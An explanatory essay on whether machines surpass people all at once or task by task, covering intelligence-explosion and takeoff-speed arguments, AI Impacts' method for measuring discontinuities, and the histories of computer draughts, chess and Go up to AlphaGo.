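# How machines have surpassed human abilities one task at a time

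## What it means for a machine to surpass people

Machines have outdone people at particular mental tasks since the middle of the twentieth century. Electronic computers replaced the clerks who did arithmetic for a living. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own, can write a passable essay in seconds. Yet people still ask when machines will surpass humans, as if it will happen on a particular date in the future.

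Early computers were called "giant brains" because they did work that had demanded human intelligence and years of training. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that the admiration faded partly because the same machines were so obviously bad at everything else, and partly because people do long sums in small written steps and so aren't impressed when a machine does the same.

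Researchers disagree about whether machines will surpass people all at once or task by task. On the single-event view, artificial intelligence (AI) will matter little until one advance brings it to or past human ability in every area. Someone who holds this view can accept every past defeat of people by machines and still regard them all as minor. On the patchwork view, machines pass people at one task after another over a long period, so no single date marks when machines surpassed people.

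### Tasks, ranges and baselines

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, such as winning a game, translating a page or finishing a drive without an accident. A narrow system does one task or a few closely related ones. A general system handles many different kinds, including some its builders never prepared it for. The chess computer Deep Blue was about as narrow as a machine can be. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would need 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to match the speed at which Deep Blue's special chips worked through chess moves. For any other purpose, the machine had about 1,000 MIPS. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), at the other extreme, is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

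On any one task, the human range runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best human. A crossing is the period in which machine performance moves from the bottom of that range to the top. Suppose a proofreading test contains 100 errors, of which a beginner finds 20 and the best proofreader alive finds 95. If a program finds 20 in 2001 and 95 in 2019, the crossing took eighteen years, and which single date to give for it is a matter of choice.

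Whether a machine has surpassed people depends partly on the human baseline, the human score that testers compare with the machine's. Testers who recruit hurried students might record a baseline of 50, while testers who hire professionals and give them an afternoon might record 85. Machines would reach "human level" years earlier by the first baseline than by the second.

"Better than humans" can mean better than the average person, the best expert or every person. Most people have never practised most skills, so a program can beat the average person at a specialised task and still lose to any keen amateur. To be better than the best expert, it has to outscore the top specialist under test conditions. Being better than every person is harder still, because even someone who has studied the program's habits must be unable to outdo it. A program can surpass the best expert years before it surpasses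 every person. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, noted in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that long after Kasparov's defeat, humans still played some parts of chess better than computers, using strategies aimed at the computers' weak points.

A machine may do a job as well as a person and still displace nobody, because the person is cheaper. Moravec wrote of the supercomputers of 1998 that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. An occupation can therefore stay the same for years after a machine sets a record, and it can change without any new record when a cheaper machine of equal quality arrives.

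### The single-event view

The classic argument for a decisive moment comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good said that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

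The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is the strictest sense of "better than humans" because it covers every intellectual task at once. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. No one did, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

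Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly each round of improvement follows the last. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer. The rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4, and all of them together take less than two years, however many there are. Now suppose that each new design is also four times as hard to find as the one before. The rounds then last 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and there is no explosion. I. J. Good assumed something like the first case. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that such feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason.

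Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument depends on only one of them, the design of machines. A machine that surpassed people at that alone might start the loop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* begins its restatement of the argument by noting that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. One can therefore believe in the explosion and still accept that, until it begins, machines will surpass people at some tasks and not others.

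A different argument suggests that machines would overtake people more suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, made it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences. People ordinarily picture intelligence as a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and continues far to the right. The line measures distance between brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ only by minor adjustments to the same design, whereas a chimpanzee's brain design is much more distant. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky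 was speechless, because he had reserved that part of the line for minds such as a computer the size of a planet.

Yudkowsky's essay is about how much room there is above Einstein and gives no dates, but Alexander spelled out what it implies for timing. A forecaster using the everyday scale might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, where the average person and Einstein are close together, AI that kept to the first two dates could, for all anyone knows, reach the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

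Suppose AI moves along the line at a constant speed and takes ten years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. If the human range is a hundredth as wide as that stretch, AI crosses it in about five weeks; if it is a thousandth as wide, in less than four days. In that time the system goes from being able to replace hardly anyone to being better than everyone, so society has almost no time to get used to AI that is roughly as good as people.

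This result assumes that the distance between brain designs is also the distance engineers have to cover, and that they cover it at an even pace. Neither assumption is obvious. Alexander remarked that mice cannot play chess, so it is unclear what mouse-level chess would be. On a task like that, the measurable scale more or less begins with a human novice. Alexander at first found the argument really convincing, but came to doubt it after Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected cases, such as chess, in which machines took decades to cross the range of human ability.

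### The patchwork view

Moravec described machines surpassing people gradually, with no single threshold. He imagined human competence as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, displacing human calculators and record clerks but leaving most people unaffected. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec wrote that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half century.

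In this image the water rises evenly because a computer is a universal machine that can in principle run a program for anything. The height of the ground varies because evolution made people very good at whatever their ancestors needed for survival and poor at things far removed from it. Computers therefore surpass people at different times on different tasks.

Machines can do more human tasks as computing power grows, and Moravec estimated how much power the hardest tasks would take. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to have that much before 2030.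 He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, which matched Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that even the best human player could apply only about a thirtieth of the brain's power to a task as unnatural as chess.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between power and ability in a comment on the same article. He argued that Moravec's examples, among them chess, image analysis and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might help little. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought. He said most intuitive skill is unconscious and needs enormous computing power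 as well as enormous stores of knowledge. If Hanson was right, progress depends on several resources, such as computing power and knowledge, that do not grow together.

Some of the tasks people find easiest are the hardest for machines. Walking across a room takes people no effort and proving a theorem takes them years of study, yet walking is harder for a machine. This is Moravec's paradox, which he stated in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain have a billion years of experience behind them, so people see and move superbly without noticing it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are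 bad at it and assume that the tasks themselves are hard.

Moravec's paradox has less evidence behind it than its fame in AI suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They pass over the thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly ignore those that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so the pattern appears whether or not it holds in general. Others still find the evolutionary explanation for the paradox useful. An essay in the newsletter Gradient Updates uses it to project which tasks in the economy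 machines will take over first, though the projection is, by the essay's own account, speculative and based on less evidence than one might like.

Narayanan's criticism is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the order in which machines will surpass people at different tasks. It is less of a problem for the patchwork view itself, which requires only that some tasks be harder for machines than others, whether or not anyone can tell in advance which ones.

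A machine's uneven abilities can still lead to sudden improvements. Its strengths and weaknesses rarely match those of people, a mismatch known as jaggedness, and many jobs require at least adequate ability in several things at once. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car. By the time it is safe enough to drive in all circumstances, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars become common. The group doubts that this happens often, because new technology can usually help a person with part of a job long before it can do all of it, which makes the gains more gradual.

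### Sudden arrival and sudden aftermath

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often conflate two claims that Ben Garfinkel separated in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). Sudden emergence is a jump from AI systems of little consequence to a very capable one. Explosive aftermath is very fast progress after a capable system exists, however gradually it arrived. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* calls the first a discontinuity to AGI rather than from it, and adds that it is often unclear which of the two people mean by a "hard takeoff".

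Good's argument is about what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists, while the reasoning from Yudkowsky's scale is about how AGI emerges. Either could be right without the other. AI might take over one part of scientific work after another for twenty years, with large effects all along, and then speed up enormously once machines could do the last part of AI research. Or a laboratory might happen on a method that turned a weak system into an AGI within a week, and then need decades for the next improvement.

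People have more time to prepare if machines approach human ability gradually than if they leap past it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual case with time to test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board, though economic and political competition makes the process muddled and hard to control. In the fast case, there is little warning. A history of machines passing human level slowly is direct evidence against sudden emergence. It is much weaker evidence about what happens afterward, because AI research is the only task in which machines' progress feeds back into the other tasks.

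### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts calls sudden progress a discontinuity when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. It gives the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. For example, if a measure has risen by 2 points a year and then gains 30 points in one step, the discontinuity is 15 years (30 ÷ 2).

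If time has passed since the previous measurement, one subtracts it. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure that had been growing by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200 units are worth 100 years of progress; five of those years would have passed anyway, which leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. In general:

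size in years = (gain ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last measurement

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* sorts discontinuities by size. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one equals at least 100. Both count as "substantial". A discontinuity is robust if the investigators judge that it clearly departs from the earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace counted ten that were both large and robust. The group excludes the first appearance of a new thing. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is uninteresting even though it would count as infinitely many years of progress.

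Deciding whether a jump is a discontinuity takes judgment, because the answer depends on which trend is used for comparison. Suppose a measure reads 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years and then jumps at once to 64. If the trend is yearly doubling, the jump represents two years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity. A straight line from the first reading to the fourth rises about 4.7 points a year, so by that trend the jump represents just over ten years of progress, which is enough to qualify. In a field that already moves fast, even a change that surprises everyone may not count as a discontinuity.

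A machine can pass quickly from beginner level to the best human level without a sudden jump in performance. When a machine's score rises steadily by 2 points a year, it crosses the whole human range in two years if a beginner scores 40 and the best human 44. If the best human scores 100, the crossing takes thirty years, or fifteen if the machine also makes a 30-point leap on the way.

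## Draughts and chess: decades from beginner to champion

Draughts and chess programs each took roughly four decades to go from beginner level to matching the best human. Both games have exact rules and a clear result, and people held tournaments in them long before computers existed, so the record is fuller than for most tasks.

Many of the first AI researchers expected chess to matter far beyond the game. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a history of the field which says that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed whoever got to the essence of great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". The mathematician Claude Shannon conceded that computer chess had no practical importance, but hoped it would help researchers attack more significant problems (quoted by AI Impacts). In 1957 the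 AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

### How a program chooses a move

Shannon outlined the basic design of a chess program in 1949, and programs still followed it half a century later, according to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999). Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips that did most of Deep Blue's computing.

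The program chooses its move by a procedure called minimax. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It scores each position at the end of these lines, usually in pawns, so that +1 means the program is about a pawn ahead. Then it works backward, giving each earlier position the score of the best available move if it is the program's turn, or of the move that is worst for the program if it is the opponent's turn, because a good opponent will find that move.

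The program doesn't need to examine most lines. Suppose it can play move A or move B. It examines B first and finds two replies, which lead to scores of +1 and +2. The opponent would choose the first, so B is worth +1. Move A allows twenty replies, and the first leads to −5. A is therefore worth −5 at most, and the program can reject it without examining the other nineteen. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the search, and the program still finds a move as good as the one a full search would find.

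Alpha-beta pruning saves a lot of work because the number of positions grows so fast as a program looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means scoring a million. With pruning and a lucky guess at which moves to examine first, the program needs to score only about the square root of that number, or 1,000 positions for six plies, so it can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

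A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If the last move it considers is a queen taking a pawn, the program counts an extra pawn and misses the recapture that loses the queen. Programs therefore follow captures further, until neither side has a worthwhile one left. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, this improved a program's play as much as searching four more plies would have. Following captures multiplied the number of positions searched by only two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

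### Why faster computers brought steady gains

Each additional ply of search multiplies the computation by roughly the same factor. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) cites an estimate that a chess program must run six times as fast to search one ply deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much each extra ply improved play by having versions of the chess machine Belle play one another at different depths. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, each ply added about 200 points on the Elo scale, on which a beginner has about 800 and the highest rating a human has reached is 2882. Above 2000, the gains shrank.

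Exponential growth in computing power produced an almost linear rise in playing strength. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power chess programs used rose by an average of 38% a year between 1957 and 2019. At that rate, it grows sixfold in about five and a half years. If a sixfold increase lets a program search one ply deeper and adds 200 rating points, the program gains about 36 points a year, close to the actual average of 37.6.

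Better hardware was only part of the reason chess programs improved. AI Impacts judges that it accounts for only about half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power explain 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but this is a correlation. Programmers' methods improved over the same decades as their computers, so some of the improvement that tracks computing power came from better software.

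Tests that change only the hardware or only the software show that both mattered. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, rates a program called Mephisto London at 2089 on a 12 MHz computer and 2195 on a 33 MHz one. Software made a larger difference when Grace compared two versions of the program Rybka on equivalent hardware, with the later version about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

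### Draughts: from 1951 to a proof

Christopher Strachey's draughts program first ran in July 1951, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Arthur Samuel showed a better one on television in February 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) places beginner level somewhere between 1956 and 1961, but warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. Part of its evidence is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when the company demonstrated Samuel's program to shareholders, which is a poor measure of how well it played. The program's 1962 win against Robert Nealey is better evidence. IBM described Nealey as a former champion of Connecticut, and although he did not win that title until 1966, he was certainly not a beginner.

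The strongest opponent was Marion Tinsley, the world draughts champion, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a program called Chinook to challenge for the title. Tinsley narrowly won their first match in 1992. In the 1994 rematch, they drew six games. Tinsley then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, eight months before his death, and Chinook became champion.

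AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 1994, which makes it 33 to 38 years long. However, six draws suggest only that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) states that Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996. Tinsley had died by then, so nobody could test Chinook against him.

The group settled the matter by solving the game. It worked backward from the end to calculate the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. It also searched forward from the start until the lines that mattered reached positions with a known result. Draughts has about 500 billion billion possible positions, but a proof can skip nearly all of them, because showing that one side can hold a draw requires only one good answer to each move by the other. Faster computers again made this possible. The group had taken seven years,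 until 1996, to calculate the positions with eight or fewer pieces, and in 2001 the same job took a month.

The 2007 proof established that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that follows the proof can never lose, even to a person who has studied all its habits. It may not be the best at beating weak players, however, because a strategy that avoids defeat is not necessarily the one that best exploits mistakes.

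### Chess: from Bernstein to Deep Blue

Alan Turing devised a chess algorithm before any computer could run it. Working through it by hand took 15 to 30 minutes a move. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 could play a whole game, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses that year as the start of the crossing, with a rating of about 800. The rating comes from an unsourced diagram in one of Moravec's books. Another unsourced chart has a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The starting point is therefore poorly supported, although an error of five years would change the length of the crossing by only about a tenth.

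Ten years after Bernstein's program, MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament and finished with one draw and four losses. By 1980, the chess computer Belle could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master.

Hsu dates the first computer win against a grandmaster to 1977 in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the entire game, and to 1988 at normal tournament speed. Fast games favour computers because people make simple mistakes when they hurry. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of fast games to a program on a personal computer by 4½ to 1½, but beat the same program 1½ to ½ at tournament speed.

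Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996. They were level after four games, but by then Kasparov had identified the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu's team decided that chess knowledge mattered more than extra speed. They built as much knowledge as they could into a new chip and made the scoring adjustable, so that between games they could change how much the program valued particular features of a position. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov resigned the final game on 11 May 1997 and lost the match 3½ to 2½.

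### 1997 or 2006

Chess machines surpassed people in 1997 if one goes by a championship match, and in 2006 if one goes by ratings. The Elo system turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the expected score per game of player A against player B is

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish association's list. The highest human rating by then was Kasparov's 2851. A 51-point difference gives Rybka an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−51/400)), or about 0.57 per game, so in 100 games it would score about 57 points to Kasparov's 43.

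Deep Blue's 3½ points from six games in 1997 is 58%, almost the same margin, but six games are very few. If Kasparov had won the last game, he would have won the match by the same score. In 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and another world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, still drew matches against leading programs. Kramnik then lost 4–2 to a program called Deep Fritz in late 2006. A machine first beat the world champion in a match under tournament conditions in 1997, but 2006 is a better date for when the best program became stronger than the best person. Going from beginner to champion took 40 years by the first date and 49 by the second.

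The later date is also open to doubt, because Rybka earned its rating mostly against other programs, while Kasparov earned his against people. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would move the crossing by about two years. The Swedish association tied its scale to the human one with games against people in 2000, but that link grows less reliable as programs improve and play only one another.

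Chess programs are now far stronger than the best human players. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 topped the fast-game list kept by CCRL, a group that rates chess programs, with a rating of 3792 (CCRL, 2026). Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. If these ratings are taken at face value, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score about half a point in 100 games against Stockfish.

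Some ratings are higher for games that begin from shuffled positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one such variant and an engine called Reckless at 4101 in another. These two ratings can't be compared directly because the lists are separate pools. Where both engines appear on the same list, they are within 8 points of each other. Stockfish has since improved further, with version 19 gaining up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests.

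### A smooth record

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the top rating on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found none that put it ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend. The largest came in 2008. The top rating had risen from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year, and then rose 303 points to 3238 within a year. That gain equals 5.3 years of earlier progress, so it put the rating a little over four years ahead of the trend. The testers had also switched to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Without those points, the jump is worth only about two years.

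The Swedish list covers programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out Deep Blue. At the end of 1997 its top program was rated 2418 and Kasparov about 2795, and no program on the list passed Kasparov's rating until 2004. If the two scales are comparable, IBM's special chips gave Deep Blue a lead of about seven years over programs that ordinary people could run. Even that would not count as a substantial discontinuity. Deep Blue also had predecessors such as Deep Thought, which won a prize in 1988 for playing at grandmaster level.

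A change of method after the series ended also had a modest effect. In 2020 Stockfish added a neural network trained to score positions, an approach that had already transformed Go. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports a gain equal to a little over two years of progress at the earlier rate.

People who followed chess ratings could see the world champion's defeat coming, but anyone who followed only the championship would have seen no change for forty years and then a sudden loss. Chess is therefore evidence against the idea that machines go from beginner to champion level in weeks, at least on tasks where they improve mainly through faster search.

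AI of a different design might progress from beginner to champion faster. Grace (2015) notes in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles, while a very rough calculation suggests that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. The best human is rated about 2,100 points above a beginner. Closing that gap through hardware alone would take 42 doublings at 50 points each, but only seven at 300. The figure for brains relies on a loose correlation between brain size and intelligence and a guess about how intelligence affects chess, so it shows little more than that faster progress is possible.

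### People and engines after the crossing

For years, people could beat chess programs of similar strength by exploiting the programs' weaknesses. In 1984 the chess master David Levy won 4–0 against Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was. According to Hsu, such results were possible because people learn during a match much better than computers do, and because the programs had serious gaps in their knowledge of chess. Kasparov exploited smaller gaps in 1996. As engines improved, they had fewer weaknesses to exploit. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11 of its engine would play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

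People also teamed up with engines. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The machines prevented blunders on both sides and took away much of Kasparov's advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were especially good at deciding what the computers should analyse.

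It is harder to say when the human partner stopped adding anything. Teams in such tournaments also differed in their computers, engines and preparation, so the results do not isolate the human contribution. A proper test would have the same engine play hundreds of games with and without a partner. The ratings offer a rough guide. In 2006, when the best engine and the best human were about 50 points apart, a strong player had a fair chance of spotting an engine's mistake. By 2020, if the Stockfish estimate is about right, a champion who overruled the engine would usually have been wrong. A person could still help by choosing openings or directing a long analysis, so the human contribution probably faded gradually over those years.

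More people play chess than ever before, and the human world championship draws larger audiences, according to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. People have also become better players. Stafford describes a study of 125 years of professional tournaments that measured how often players chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranks best. The share has risen steadily, and faster among players born after about 1980, who could learn from strong programs when they were young. Some of that rise may be imitation, since the younger players trained with engines and the study compares their moves with an engine's. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is higher than it would have been without engines, which would mean that machines have raised the top of the human range.

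### Why chess was not the key to intelligence

Early researchers hoped that a program would have to think somewhat like people do to play great chess. Some programmers tried to make computers recognise patterns and form plans, but Schaeffer and colleagues recall that they struggled to capture human knowledge and write it down for a machine. Searching through possible moves with little chess knowledge worked better. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a July 1997 magazine article, Deep Blue's creators had always gone to extraordinary lengths to exploit speed.

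Deep Blue's defeat in 1996 showed that speed alone was not enough, but the knowledge its builders added was useful only for chess. The search method works on other problems only if they resemble a board game, with a complete list of possible moves, exact rules for what each move does and a quick way to score the result. Tasks such as comforting a friend or running a shop have none of these.

The researchers could have seen from human players that skill at chess need not come with general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, remark that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Still, a person who plays well has shown that they can learn something difficult, and they can use that ability elsewhere. Deep Blue had no such general ability, because its builders designed its skill for one game.

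## Go: slow progress, then a jump

The search method that won at chess did badly at Go, and for decades a keen amateur could beat any program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why looking ahead was not enough

According to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn in Go and 35 in chess. Looking four plies ahead without pruning therefore means scoring about 3.9 billion positions in Go, but only 1.5 million in chess. Even with the best possible pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess. If computing power for Go programs grew by 38% a year, as it did for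 chess programs, they could search one ply deeper every eight and a half years, compared with every five and a half years for chess.

That would have slowed Go programs without stopping them. The greater difficulty was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can estimate fairly well who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike and most stay on the board, so the score depends on which groups will survive. This may become clear only dozens of moves later and can depend on stones on the far side of the board. A program that can't score positions accurately gains little by searching more of them.

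Some programmers tried to write human knowledge of Go down as rules. The essay *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* describes one such program, GnuGo, which relied on local shapes, missed how different parts of the board affected one another, and wasted moves protecting groups that were already safe. GnuGo was better than only about a quarter of casual players.

### From beginner to strong amateur

Go ranks start at 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu. The amateur dan ranks come next and count up from 1, and professionals have a separate dan scale. To make an uneven game fair, the weaker player gets extra stones on the board at the start, roughly one for each rank of difference.

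Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, judges that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The evidence is mostly informed guesses, because early programs seldom played in human tournaments. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old child. According to Slate Star Codex, the program had an 11-stone handicap in its favour.

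A method called Monte Carlo tree search brought faster progress from 2006. It gets around the scoring problem by playing games out to the end, where counting the score is easy. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it, called playouts, and records how often each side wins. If Black wins 700 of 1,000 playouts, the position is probably good for Black. The program also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and runs more playouts from those that have done well, so its estimates become most accurate for the most promising moves. The method would find perfect play with unlimited playouts, but with a limited number it can misjudge a position badly because the moves in the playouts are often poor.

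By 2009, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, the first programs held low amateur dan ranks on KGS, a server where people play Go online. In 2010 MogoTW beat the professional Catalin Taranu after receiving a seven-stone handicap. Two years later Zen needed only five stones to beat Takemiya Masaki, who held the top professional rank. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that Zen improved by close to one dan a year on KGS.

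### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, kept Monte Carlo tree search but added neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts. A policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each legal move, so the search has fewer moves to consider. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to look as far ahead.

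DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS. It learned to predict the human player's move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. But a network that predicts human moves well can still miss winning ones.

In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

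Self-play also supplied the training data for the value network. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same winner. So the team had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. It was then almost as accurate on new positions as on those it had seen. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the improved policy network, and took about 15,000 times less computation.

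During a game, AlphaGo repeats the following steps thousands of times before each move:

1. It starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The policy network gives each legal move there a probability.
3. The value network scores the position, a fast playout to the end of the game gives a second score, and AlphaGo averages the two.
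4. It adds the result to the running average of every move that led there.

In simplified form, the rule for choosing which move to follow is

priority of a move = average result so far + (policy network's probability ÷ (1 + times tried))

Results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Suppose AlphaGo has tried move A nine times with an average result of 0.2, and the policy network gives the move a probability of 0.5. Its priority is 0.2 + 0.5/10, or 0.25. Move B has averaged 0.1, but AlphaGo has tried it only once, and its probability is 0.4. Its priority is 0.1 + 0.4/2, or 0.3, so AlphaGo explores B next. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

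Each part of AlphaGo contributed to its strength. In DeepMind's tests, the single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2890. The rating fell to 2416 without the value network, to 2177 without playouts, and to 1517 with the policy network alone and no search. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger self-trained one. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. They also note that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against its first professional opponent than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

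### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, and won all five formal games. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

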